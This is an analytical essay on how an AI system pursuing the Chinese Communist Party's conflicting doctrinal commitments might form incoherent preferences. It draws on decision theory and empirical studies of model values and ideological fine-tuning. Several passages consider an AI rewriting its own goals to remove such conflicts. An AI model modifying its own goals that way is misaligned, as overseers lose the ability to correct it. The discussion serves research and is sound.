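# Contradictory official doctrines as an AI's goals, and the pressure to make them coherent

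## Doctrines with conflicting commitments, and what it means to give them to an AI

An official doctrine is a body of political commitments that a state or ruling party treats as binding. Doctrines that last tend to collect conflicting commitments, such as a market economy and class struggle, or national sovereignty and internationalism. The people who govern under a doctrine manage these conflicts by judgment and habit, and often leave them unresolved. A capable AI system that held the doctrine as its own goals might try to resolve them. Philosophers and economists have a theory of agents with conflicting preferences and the losses they can suffer, and AI safety researchers have asked whether an agent able to rewrite itself would remove the conflicts. No published study appears to apply that theory to official doctrines, so anyone studying the question has to combine the theory with the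 doctrinal texts.

The Constitution of the Communist Party of China contains two clear examples, both in its preamble, the General Program. The wording adopted in the last revision, in October 2022, is still in force because the power to amend it belongs to the Party's national congress, which next meets in the second half of 2027. Article 20 of the Chinese original, *中国共产党章程* (2022), sets out the amendment power, and the date comes from the state news agency Xinhua's *CPC initiates election process for delegates to 21st national congress* (2026).

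For example, the official English version of the Party's constitution, Qiushi's *Constitution of the Communist Party of China* (2023), commits the Party to upholding and improving "the socialist market economy" and giving market forces a "decisive role" in allocating resources. It also states that "a certain amount of class struggle will continue to exist" for a long time and may even sharpen, though it is "no longer the principal contradiction", the Party's term for the conflict it declares decisive at a given stage. "A certain amount" translates the Chinese a little loosely. The original phrase, 在一定范围内, means "within a certain scope", which limits where class struggle applies rather than how much of it there is. An earlier translation, Xinhua's *Full text of Constitution of Communist Party of China* (2012), uses "within a certain scope". An AI could therefore start from a slightly different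 commitment depending on which translation it learned the doctrine from.

The other example concerns foreign policy. The Party promises to "safeguard China's independence and sovereignty" and to deal with other states on five principles, among them "mutual noninterference in internal affairs". In the same paragraph it promises to "build a community with a shared future for mankind", with universal security and common prosperity. These commitments can conflict. Common security against epidemics, for instance, might require one government to press another about its internal affairs.

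The commitments in each example are logically compatible. A country can have both markets and some class struggle, and states can cooperate a good deal without interfering in each other's affairs. But some decisions serve one commitment at the expense of the other, and the General Program gives uneven guidance on those. It makes economic development the "central task", which all other work must serve, and that seems to favour the market. But it also makes communism the Party's "highest ideal and ultimate goal". It does not rank non-interference against the shared future.

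### Why doctrines accumulate such pairs

The two examples entered the doctrine at different times. The constitution that the Communist Party of China (1982) adopted at the start of the reform period already included non-interference and the class-struggle sentence, with the phrase "within certain limits", but it did not mention a socialist market economy. The Party made that the target of economic reform at its 1992 congress, as MDWiki's *14th National Congress of the Chinese Communist Party* records. By 2012 the constitution gave market forces a "basic" role in allocating resources, and by 2022 the role had become "decisive", while the class-struggle sentence hardly changed. The state constitution, a separate document, changed in a similar way. In translations hosted by the University of Southern California, the 1982 preamble has class struggle continuing "within certain limits" and does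 not mention a market economy, while the 1999 amendment includes the duty to develop one.

In foreign policy, the Party kept non-interference but replaced the commitment that was in tension with it. The 1982 General Program also contained "proletarian internationalism", a promise to unite with workers and oppressed peoples everywhere in a common struggle against imperialism. That promise has since been removed, and the shared future for mankind now occupies roughly its place. An AI built on either the 1982 or the 2022 text would have to reconcile sovereignty with some wider loyalty, but that loyalty would be very different in each case.

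The Chinese Communist Party adds doctrines much more often than it replaces them. Its 1982 constitution named two guides to action, Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought. The current constitution names six and presents each addition as a continuation and development of those before it. The drafters of the 2022 revision, the ninth since reform began according to Xinhua's *Zooming into CPC Constitution's latest revision process* (2022), were told to include the latest theory. In October 2026 the Central Committee announced a further body of ideas, Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building, and said it had "enriched and developed" Marxist theory (Xinhua, *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee*, 2026).

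The problem extends beyond China. Bendor (2025), in *The Cognitive Complexity of Ideologies and the Ambitious Aspirations of Ideologists*, argues that inconsistency is almost inevitable in any ideology of some complexity. Even an elaborate ideology is far simpler than the society it describes, so some of its forecasts will be wrong and it will miss some important events altogether. No major Western ideology before 1950, for example, anticipated climate change. Ideologists usually respond by borrowing parts from elsewhere rather than starting again, which is how ecosocialism and Islamic nationalism came about. The more parts an ideology has, the more likely it is that two of them will conflict, though a particular addition may not cause a conflict. Bendor points out that a carbon tax fits comfortably into free-market economics, which has had a theory of taxing harmful side effects for a century.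 But an ideology simple enough for someone to find and remove every inconsistency would be too simple to guide a modern government.

Bendor also divides the statements in an ideology into factual claims, statements of value, and injunctions about what to do, which is useful for reading the Chinese examples. American revolutionary ideology had a conflict of values, since its defenders prized both individual liberty and property rights, and the property included enslaved people. The framers of the US Constitution knew about the conflict and postponed resolving it. The German Social Democrats of the 1890s nearly all agreed on values, but one of their factual claims conflicted with the evidence. Marx had predicted that workers would grow poorer under capitalism, and German workers had visibly grown richer. Eduard Bernstein, a prominent member, pointed this out and recommended taking power through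 elections. The party's leaders quietly pursued elections and left the theory as it was.

Under this classification, the class-struggle sentence is a factual claim that class struggle will persist, while the commitment to a market economy is an injunction. Whether they conflict depends on what the Party, or an AI acting on its doctrine, is supposed to do about class struggle, which the sentence doesn't specify. The foreign-policy example is closer to Bendor's definition of a value conflict, in which an ideology values two things that nobody can both achieve to the full extent it prescribes. Bendor adds that ideologies with such a conflict often lack guidance on how to settle it.

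A doctrine can also be inconsistent because many people write it. Bendor illustrates this with a voting puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet found over two centuries ago. In a drafting committee of three, one member might rank growth above equality and equality above security. Another ranks equality above security and security above growth. The third ranks security above growth and growth above equality. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the committee's is circular, because it votes two to one for growth over equality, equality over security, and security over growth. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no voting rule can always avoid such results while meeting a few mild-looking conditions, including that no single person dictates the outcome. A party can therefore avoid the problem if its leader settles the ranking alone. It is less clear whether a doctrine that carries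 forward the ideas of five successive leaders avoids it.

### Reciting, obeying and pursuing a doctrine

"Giving a doctrine to an AI" can mean at least three things, and the doctrine's inconsistencies matter much more in some of them than in others. For example, an official might bring an AI system into a dispute between a profitable private delivery company and its striking couriers.

The system might only recite the doctrine. When asked for the Party's position, it quotes the passage on the market economy and the passage on class struggle. Both quotations are accurate, and the system doesn't have to reconcile them, just as a library can hold both Adam Smith and Marx.

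The AI might obey the doctrine as a set of rules that its output must not break, much as Chinese regulations already require public chatbots to respect official values. Given a draft settlement, it would check the draft against each rule. Conflicting rules can cause trouble here because they meet Bendor's definition of an inconsistent strategy, which gives different instructions for the same situation in different places. But the AI can easily avoid resolving the conflict by refusing the task, referring the matter to a superior, or applying whichever rule its operators listed first. Once the case is closed, it has no further goal concerning couriers.

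Or the system might pursue the doctrine, choosing actions that bring the world closer to the doctrine's aims. Suppose it interprets the class-struggle sentence, contestably, as an aim to strengthen labour against capital. It then has two aims in the strike, and any available settlement that better serves one serves the other less well. Refusing to act doesn't remove the conflict, because the strike will still end in a way that affects both aims. The same conflict will recur in many later disputes, so a system that favours different aims at different times can undo its own work. Other parties may notice this pattern and exploit it. If the system can change its own goals, it has a reason to consider doing so.

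Coherence becomes a pressing question only when an AI pursues a doctrine as a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page from a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the general point that coherence arguments apply only to things with preferences that their own choices might thwart. In practice, pursuing a doctrine won't always be clearly distinct from obeying it. A system that its developers meant to be obedient might come to pursue the rules' purpose, and it is an open question whether training on a doctrine produces anything as definite as a goal.

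### Preference, utility and coherence

The theory needs only a few terms, and fruit is enough to explain them. Suppose a shopper takes an apple whenever the alternative is a pear, and a pear whenever the alternative is a quince. These dispositions to choose one thing over another are *preferences*. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes: 10 for the apple, say, 6 for the pear and 0 for the quince. The sizes of the numbers start to matter when the shopper is uncertain what a choice will bring. If the stallholder offers a closed bag that is equally likely to hold an apple or a quince, the bag's *expected utility* is the average of the two numbers weighted by their probabilities:

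½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

That is less than 6, so the shopper takes the pear. An agent is *coherent*, in the standard sense, if there is some set of numbers for which it always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

If the shopper also prefers a quince to an apple, no numbers will fit, because the apple's would have to be higher than the pear's, the pear's higher than the quince's, and the quince's higher than the apple's. AI Impacts uses the same three fruits to show what can go wrong. The shopper would pay a little each time to swap an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for the original apple, and would end up with the same apple and less money. Preferences that run in a circle form a *cycle*, and the series of trades is a *money pump*.

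A doctrine is perhaps more likely to have missing preferences than circular ones, like a shopper with no settled view about apples and pears. The General Program does not rank the shared future against non-interference. Whether a missing preference exposes an agent to loss the way a circular one does is a harder question, and it is disputed.

The prospect of loss gives an agent some reason to make its preferences coherent, and AI Impacts calls this push *coherence pressure*. It allows that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. AI Impacts suggests that an agent can change without outside help only if it can detect the problem, faces a realistic loss large enough to be worth attention, is moved by that loss to become coherent, and is able to alter its own preferences. An AI pursuing a party doctrine could fail to detect the problem, since the conflicting sentences are far apart in a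 long document and the conflict shows up only in certain decisions.

Where the pressure does make an agent more coherent, AI Impacts expects the agent to end up much as it began, only less conflicted. Its example is a creature that is indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, and that later settles on an exchange rate of exactly twelve. An observer could have predicted the range but not the exact number. Nobody has written down a comparable range for trade-offs between class struggle and market growth.

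Two questions remain. If an agent could modify itself, which of a doctrine's conflicts would it resolve? And could someone who had read the doctrine and knew how developers had trained the agent predict how it would resolve them?

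## From doctrinal text to preferences: when a contradiction in words becomes a conflict in choice

Two sentences that seem to contradict each other don't necessarily give an agent contradictory preferences. Preferences are between options, and a sentence about markets or class struggle doesn't mention any. To turn the sentence into a preference, someone (a developer, an official or the AI itself) has to decide what the sentence requires, which choices it applies to, how well each option satisfies it, and what to do when another commitment favours a different option. Depending on those decisions, the same two sentences can produce a consistent ranking, a circular one, or none.

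Suppose an AI has to recommend a policy for an industry, and takes two aims from the Party's doctrine. One is market growth, and the other is a set of class aims, such as strengthening labour against capital. The AI scores three policies from 0 to 10 on each aim. The scores are illustrative.

| Policy | Market growth | Class aims |
|---|---|---|
| A: private-led | 10 | 0 |
| B: mixed | 6 | 6 |
| D: state-led | 1 | 10 |

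Policy A is better than B for growth, and B is better than D, but the order is reversed for class aims. This can turn out in five ways. The conflict may exist only in the wording, the commitments may apply to different areas or periods, or one may have priority over the other. If none of these is true, the agent may have no preference between the policies, or its preferences may form a cycle.

### The official defence: markets as an instrument

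Chinese leaders have long held that markets and socialism do not conflict. In October 1985 the editor-in-chief of *Time* asked Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, whether corruption under the reforms pointed to a contradiction between the two. Deng replied that a totally planned economy had held back production, so China was using some capitalist methods, "but only as methods" (*There Is No Fundamental Contradiction Between Socialism and a Market Economy*, 1985). He attached two conditions, that the public sector would stay predominant and that the country would seek common prosperity and avoid polarization. In *Planning and the Market Are Both Means of Developing the Productive Forces* (1987), he told Party leaders that planning and markets are socialist if they serve socialism and capitalist if they serve capitalism, noting that Japan and the United States had planning too.

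This is still the official position. In June 2026 Xinhua recounted how the Communist Party of China adopted the market economy in 1992, and quoted Deng's remark from earlier that year that capitalism has planning and socialism has markets.

The official defence makes the doctrine's conflict one of wording only, because an agent that values markets only as a means has one final aim, socialism. It compares A, B and D by how far each advances that aim, and it treats the growth scores as evidence of what serves socialism, not as a separate goal. If markets stopped serving socialism, the agent would drop them without any internal conflict.

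Someone who accepts the defence could also object to the score table. Deng expected market reforms to strengthen the public sector and help the whole country prosper, so a well-run mixed policy might score highly on both aims. If some policy scored 10 on both, the AI could choose it and face no conflict. But whether such a policy exists is a factual question, and the Party's own assessment has been mixed. In a 2015 speech, *Opening Up New Frontiers for Marxist Political Economy in Contemporary China*, the current leader, Xi (2020), credited China's economic success partly to combining the strengths of markets and socialism, but also acknowledged that the income gap had widened and that wages made up a relatively low share of primary income.

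Since Deng's time, it has become harder to read the doctrine as treating markets only as a tool. *Building a High-Standard Socialist Market Economy* (Mu, 2023), an article in the Party's theoretical journal, describes the market economy as "an integral part of the basic socialist economic systems". The constitution, in Qiushi's translation, also lists it among the basic economic systems, alongside public ownership as the mainstay. An AI that learned the doctrine from these texts might come to value the market economy as part of socialism, and would then be reluctant to give markets up even if they served workers badly.

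The ends can also conflict with each other. Xi repeats Deng's definition of the essence of socialism, which includes both developing the productive forces and eliminating exploitation and polarization, in order to bring about common prosperity. Markets may be only a means to the first, but the policy that does most for production may do little against exploitation. A defender can consistently treat common prosperity as the single final aim and everything else as a means to it. The original trade-off would remain, because the AI would still need to know how much growth contributes as much to common prosperity as a given reduction in exploitation.

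### Different areas, different periods, and priority

The instrumental defence is about markets and socialism and doesn't settle what to do about class struggle. The original Chinese phrase, "within a certain scope", suggests that class aims would decide matters inside that scope and growth would decide the rest. An agent that followed this rule would have no conflict as long as every decision fell clearly inside or outside the scope. An AI that learned the English wording, "a certain amount", might instead give class aims a small weight in every decision.

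The Party often limits its commitments in this way. Under One Country, Two Systems, Hong Kong and Macao keep capitalist economies within a socialist state. The Party also limits commitments by time. The constitution places China in a "primary stage of socialism" that will last over a century. In *The Important Original Contributions of Xi Jinping's Economic Thought*, a 2025 *Guangming Daily* article, Jian and Nie use this stage to explain a departure from Marx, who expected production for the market to wither away under socialism. They argue that Marx could not have foreseen China's primary stage, in which the country cannot yet do without such production. On this view, markets and a socialism without markets belong to different periods.

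In November 2026 Liu Xuemei, a researcher at a theory centre in Ningxia, set out the Communist Party of China's position on markets and government in the newspaper *Economic Daily*. She divided their roles by sector and by economic conditions. Markets can regulate industries that are already fully competitive, while the government guides and supports strategic emerging industries and those that serve the public interest. The market's decisive role deserves more emphasis when the economy is running smoothly, but the government should intervene more strongly in a downturn.

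Preferences that depend on circumstances can be consistent. Favouring D in a slump and A in a boom is no more contradictory than taking an umbrella only when it rains. Such preferences are harder to apply when a case fits two categories, as with electric cars, which are arguably both a competitive industry and a strategic one. The category that applies can also change, because the constitution allows that class struggle may sharpen "under certain circumstances", and someone has to judge when those circumstances have arrived. For an AI pursuing the doctrine, that judgment could matter more than any score in the table.

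Another way to avoid conflict is *lexical priority*, under which one commitment always decides and the other only breaks ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. The Party comes close to this when it requires all other work to serve economic development. ChinaFile's *Deng's Last Campaign*, a 1992 essay by the China scholar Roderick MacFarquhar, describes Deng's motto of "one center and the two basic points", with economic development as the centre. According to MacFarquhar, the veteran leaders who returned to power with Deng after the Cultural Revolution agreed on putting economics above class struggle.

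The Party probably doesn't intend strict lexical priority for growth. An agent following that rule would choose A over a policy that scored 9.9 on growth and 10 on class aims, because the difference in growth would decide the choice. Xi insists that the dominant role of public ownership "must not change", with no exception for cases where changing it would speed up growth. The constitution also places political principles, including the socialist path and Party leadership, alongside economic development in the Party's basic line. A more plausible rule would first exclude any policy that ended the dominance of public ownership, then choose the remaining policy that produced the most growth. Whether A passed the first step would depend on how much of the economy it left in private hands.

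Lexical priority never produces a cycle, but it can produce a ranking that no utility function represents. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) gives the classic proof. Suppose growth and class aims can each take any value from 0 to 1, and growth has priority. At each level of growth, the best class outcome needs a higher utility than the worst, so there is an interval between the two. Intervals for different growth levels can't overlap, because more growth always ranks higher. Each interval therefore contains a fraction that no other interval contains. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so no such utilities exist. With only three policies, it is easy to find utilities in the right order.

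### How the same scores give a gap or a cycle

The doctrine doesn't always set a boundary between growth and class aims or rank them. When it does neither, an AI pursuing both needs a rule for choosing between them in a conflict, and the rule it uses strongly affects its preferences.

A cautious rule would be to prefer one option to another only when both commitments favour it. This rule yields no preferences among the three policies. A beats B on growth, 10 to 6, but loses on class aims, 0 to 6. B beats D on growth, 6 to 1, but loses on class aims, 6 to 10. The gaps are widest between A and D, where A wins on growth, 10 to 1, but loses on class aims, 0 to 10.

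Each of these pairs is a *preferential gap*, which differs from indifference. Suppose an official improves the mixed policy so that it scores 7 on both aims, and call the result B+. Both commitments favour B+ over B, so the AI prefers it. If the AI had been indifferent between A and B, it should now prefer B+ to A. But A still has the higher growth score, so the cautious rule still gives no preference between A and B+.

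A different rule would let the situation determine which commitment applies. A model of choice by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List allows for this. In *Where do preferences come from?* (2010), they base an agent's preferences on whichever properties of the options are salient to it, so its preferences may change when other properties become salient. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), they use this idea to explain framing effects, where the way a choice is presented affects the outcome.

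An AI could plausibly treat doctrinal commitments this way, though neither work is about political doctrine. An investment ministry asks it to compare A with B, and later B with D. These look like questions about growth, so it prefers A to B and B to D. Then a trade union asks it to compare D with A in terms of the position of workers. The AI now applies its class aims and prefers D to A, which makes its preferences cyclic.

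| Choice | Growth favours | Class aims favour | Preference if both must agree | Preference if framing decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | None | A, on growth |
| B or D | B | D | None | B, on growth |
| D or A | A | D | None | D, on class aims |

Each answer in the last column follows from a real commitment and the correct scores, so someone checking the answers one at a time would find nothing wrong. They would see the fault only by comparing all three, and a person who controlled the framing could use it to lead the AI through a series of losing trades.

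With three pairs and two ways to frame each, there are eight combinations, and two of them produce cycles. One is the cycle in the table. The other is its reverse, which arises when class aims decide the first two choices and growth decides the third. The remaining six combinations give a consistent ranking. An AI that always saw the policies in the same frame would never form a cycle. But a doctrine with three commitments can produce one without any framing if the AI prefers whichever policy most of the commitments favor, as in Condorcet's voting paradox, with commitments in place of committee members.

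Under a third rule, support from either commitment is enough to justify a choice. In *Preference Structures*, Nishimura and Ok (2018) study agents that are sure of some preferences but must also choose when they are unsure. They prove that a single collection of rankings can account for both. The agent is sure of a preference when all the rankings agree on it, and it may choose an option when at least one ranking supports it. If the two rankings here are based on growth and class aims, the AI is sure of no preference among A, B and D, and might choose either policy in every pair. To an observer, it would look indifferent among all three.

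The three rules therefore turn the same doctrine and scores into gaps, apparent indifference or a cycle. Someone who knew the doctrine and agreed with the AI about every score still couldn't predict its preferences without knowing which rule it used.

### Which conflicts an agent can settle by filling in gaps

A *completion* of an agent's preferences is a full ranking that keeps every strict preference the agent already has and fills in the gaps. An agent *weakly prefers* one option to another if it either prefers it or is exactly indifferent. Its preferences are *Suzumura consistent* if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one, so a cycle made up entirely of indifference is allowed. In 1976, the economist Kotaro Suzumura proved that preferences have a completion if and only if they meet this condition.

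The condition is weaker than transitivity, which requires an agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z to weakly prefer X to Z as well. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that transitivity is too strong a requirement for an agent that can't compare all its options. Bradley's example is a teacher who knows students' marks only to within a range and treats overlapping ranges as equal.

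- Ann has 80–90 in maths and 60–70 in English.
- Bob has 56–65 in maths and 66–75 in English.
- Carol has 75–85 in maths and 55–65 in English.

The teacher ranks Ann above Bob, since Ann is clearly better at maths and their English ranges overlap. Bob and Carol come out equal, as each is clearly better at one subject. Ann's ranges overlap with Carol's in both subjects, and the teacher doesn't rank the two against each other. Transitivity would require the teacher to place Ann above Carol, but Bradley thinks this is optional. The rankings are Suzumura consistent, because no chain of them leads from Carol back to Ann. If the teacher wanted a full ranking, however, Ann would have to go above Carol, because Ann is above Bob and Bob is level with Carol.

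Gorno and Monteiro use two even smaller examples, which also apply to the three policies. If an AI prefers A to B and B to D, and has no preference between A and D, its preferences aren't transitive, but scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and D still fit them. If it also prefers D to A, no scores fit. The AI can settle the first conflict by filling the gap with a preference for A over D, but it can't settle the second that way.

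Under the cautious rule, the AI has no strict preferences among A, B and D, so any ranking of the three is a completion, and the AI can settle the conflict without going against anything it already prefers. With the cycle, however, every full ranking of A, B and D reverses or erases at least one of the three preferences. The AI must first give one up, and its choice affects which policy ranks highest.

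Under the rule that lets either commitment justify a choice, the AI appears indifferent among A, B and D, which is Suzumura consistent. But if the AI treats this as real indifference, adding B+ creates a cycle. Class aims support choosing B over A, and growth supports choosing A over B+, so the AI weakly prefers B to A and A to B+. Yet it strictly prefers B+ to B, because both commitments favour B+. An AI that treats gaps in its preferences as ties can therefore become inconsistent as soon as someone offers a slightly better version of one option.

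Bradley concludes that Suzumura consistent preferences are not vulnerable to money pumps, because they rule out any cycle that contains a strict preference. That would make the cautious rule safe and the framing rule dangerous. The Party's constitution doesn't specify either rule, so an AI would have to get its rule elsewhere, most likely from training.

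## What training on conflicting principles leaves in a model

Training shapes how a model handles conflicting principles, and in China developers train models under a legal duty. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The twelve official values include patriotism, dedication, civility and the rule of law. The measures took effect in August 2023 and, though called interim, still appear to be in force. White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China*, a law firm's guide to AI rules, treats them as current.

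The duty is narrower than the Party's doctrine. Along with it, the Measures list content that a service must not produce, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or divide the country, but they mention neither the market economy nor class struggle. They also exempt models that companies and universities develop but don't offer to the public.

Since November 2025, a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has listed 31 risks, eight of which count as violations of the core socialist values. Its reference test uses at least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more for each of those eight risks. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The test also includes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it shouldn't, some of them about China's political system and history. The editors of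 the English translation, at Georgetown University, doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

A model with circular preferences could pass this test, because testers judge each answer separately and the standard sets a minimum share of acceptable answers. For example, the AI described earlier gave an investment ministry and a trade union advice that formed a cycle among policies A, B and D. None of its three answers contains forbidden content, so all three pass.

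### Whether Chinese models hold official values

The legal duty could give Chinese models noticeably different values from American ones. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, looked for a difference by giving two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. One was a moral questionnaire with 36 statements, including one about teaching children to be loyal to their country. The other was 19 questions from the World Values Survey about how justifiable actions such as divorce or euthanasia are. They gave the surveys in English and in Chinese. In some runs they told the model it was Chinese, in others they told it it was American, and in the rest they didn't mention nationality. They repeated each combination 20 times and compared the average answers with those of about 500 people from each country on the first survey and over 2,300 from each on the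 second.

All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower than to Americans, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. On the moral questionnaire, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference to the gap. Using a respondent's own language or nationality in the prompt raised a model's similarity to that person by at most about 0.04.

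But the surveys measure personal morality, and a model could answer them like an American while following the Party line on Taiwan. The moral questionnaire also distinguishes the two populations poorly, since the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people.

Chinese models show official influence on political subjects. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, on subjects such as Xinjiang and Taiwan. Two AI judges checked whether each of 21,708 answers advanced the Chinese government's account. Asking in Chinese rather than English roughly tripled the odds of such an answer, and the effect appeared in every model, including the two from outside China. Chinese models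 gave these answers 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the others, depending on the judge.

Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals became rarer and answers that followed the official account became more common. The cause is unclear because the four models also differ in size and the newest has a different design. The change matters because refusing is an easy way for an AI to avoid ranking two commitments. A model that answers every sensitive question has to take some position, and if the position varies with the language of the question, its choices may be incoherent.

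### Training for official answers, one question at a time

Developers can push a model much further towards official positions by training it specifically for that. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Alignment*, started with a Chinese-adapted, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. They trained it on 33.7 gigabytes of official news, policies, meeting records and books. They then fine-tuned it on questions with approved answers and on statements that contradict the official position, each paired with a rebuttal. For the last stage, one AI model wrote provocative questions, a larger one wrote answers in line with official values, and a third discarded answers that were evasive, incomplete or off-message. This produced 64,238 more training examples.

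They evaluated the result, VC-LLM, on 174 questions in five areas. A small Qwen model scored each answer from 0 to 5 against China's "mainstream ideology and values". An answer wholly in line with them got 5, a neutral one 3, a contrary one 1, and one that avoided the question 0. In a check, its scores exactly matched those of human annotators about 87% of the time.

| Area (average score out of 5) | VC-LLM | VC-LLM without last stage | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
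|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | 4.69 | 3.95 | 4.65 | 3.11 |
| Human rights | 4.77 | 3.50 | 3.90 | 2.87 |
| Religion | 5.00 | 3.79 | 4.84 | 2.53 |
| Politics | 4.90 | 3.45 | 4.19 | 2.93 |
| Ethnicity | 4.83 | 3.83 | 4.39 | 2.17 |
| All, in Chinese | 4.80 | 3.72 | 4.40 | 2.86 |
| All, in English | 4.59 | 2.06 | 3.60 | 2.10 |

The last stage helped most in English, where it more than doubled the model's score. So even a small model can learn to state official positions fairly reliably in two languages.

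But the scores can't show whether the model's positions fit together, because the judge sees only one question and one answer at a time. The model could score 5 points by defending non-interference when asked whether foreign governments may criticise how a country runs its hospitals. It could score another 5 by appealing to the shared future for mankind when asked whether countries owe each other openness during an epidemic. The scoring guide doesn't indicate which principle should prevail when a single case raises both.

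Training of this kind might even encourage inconsistency. It filters out evasive answers, so the remaining examples take a firm position. A model trained on them may learn to commit to whichever principle the question brings up. That would be close to the framing rule, which produced the cycle among A, B and D.

### Cases that force a choice

A better test puts two principles into the same case. In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) built such cases from official Chinese values. They collected 257,609 short rules of conduct, sorted them under the twelve core socialist values, and combined conflicting rules into 404,505 dilemmas. They put 10,998 of these to 17 models, and the models disagreed on 7,191 (65%).

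The collection is only a rough substitute for Party doctrine. Over a quarter of the rules first gathered for it came from English-language sources. An AI model filtered these for fit with Chinese values, and many of them concern everyday behaviour. Disagreement between models also doesn't show that any one of them is inconsistent, since each of the 17 could have a clear but different ranking of the same values. The disagreement does suggest that learning the official values isn't enough to settle which comes first.

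Western developers have a similar problem with *model specifications*, the documents that set out how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in conversation, including "national sovereignty" and "diplomatic cooperation". They drew random pairs of values and had AI models write requests that could only be satisfied by favouring one value over the other. They gave over 300,000 of these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and another AI model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

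Some of this disagreement came from the specifications. Zhang and colleagues used three AI judges to check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five models failed to comply on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of requests where the models disagreed strongly. When five models give quite different answers and none complies, probably no answer could, and the researchers found contradictory principles when they read such cases. In other cases, very different answers all complied because the specification was too vague to rule any of them out. The judges often disagreed about what it required, and any two of them reached the same verdict only about 70% of the time.

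OpenAI wrote its specification to guide models, but it still leaves many conflicts unresolved. The Communist Party of China wrote its General Program for human officials, who can consult superiors, and it contains far less guidance on particular cases. An AI trained on it would probably face more unresolved conflicts. Zhang and colleagues also found that models from different developers tended to respond differently when a specification was ambiguous. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, for example, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency. If two companies trained models on the same doctrine, their models might likewise resolve its conflicts differently.

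### Whether a written priority settles the matter

A doctrine's writers could try to prevent this by stating which commitment comes first. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tested how well models follow such statements. They wrote a 26-clause constitution covering ten values, along with requests that put two of the values in tension, such as a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional. Five small open models answered each request under a clause that put one value first, and again under one that reversed the priority. Another AI model judged how well each answer preserved each value.

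To see how far models had leanings of their own, Che and Wu measured how well the direction of a clause (which of two values it puts first) predicts, on its own, whether a model will break it. The score is 0.5 if the model breaks the clause equally often in both directions, and 1 if it always favours the same value whatever the clause says. Three Qwen models scored between 0.69 and 0.72, averaged over three pairs of values. For example, a model would score about 0.70 on a single pair if it broke the clause 15 times out of 100 in one direction and 50 out of 100 in the other. A written priority had some effect, but it worked much better when it agreed with what the model already tended to do.

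Che and Wu could often detect the outcome before the model wrote anything. They trained a simple predictor on the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a request. This predictor scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on the same measure, compared with about 0.70 or less for one given only the text. It still scored between 0.73 and 0.79 on requests without a priority clause. Altering one Qwen model's activations along a related direction shifted the trade-off the intended way on all eight pairs of values they tried.

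This is some evidence that models have stable priorities, at least between broad types of value. Che and Wu mainly found a contrast between helpfulness or user autonomy and protective values such as harmlessness and privacy. Their method was less reliable at separating one protective value from another, such as honesty from privacy. A clash between sovereignty and common security arguably belongs with these harder cases, since neither is about giving users what they ask for. Che and Wu also put the clauses in the prompt, and training a model on a ranked doctrine might produce stronger compliance.

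### Whether one model's choices fit a single ranking

A model can have tendencies without having coherent preferences, which require its choices across many cases to fit together. Researchers disagree about how far they do. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argued that large language models have coherent preferences that a utility function can represent, and that coherence increases as models get larger and more capable. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that it is always possible to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They think the real test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases.

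To find out, they took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. This extends the comparison between the mixed policy B and its improved version B+ from two versions to seven. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model passes the test for a given alternative if it never becomes less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improves. It fails if, for example, it prefers the fourth version to the alternative but prefers the alternative to the fifth version, which is better than the fourth.

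When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time, but they passed only 59.5% of the time on average against the fixed alternatives. Letting a model reason before answering usually raised the pass rate.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
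| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

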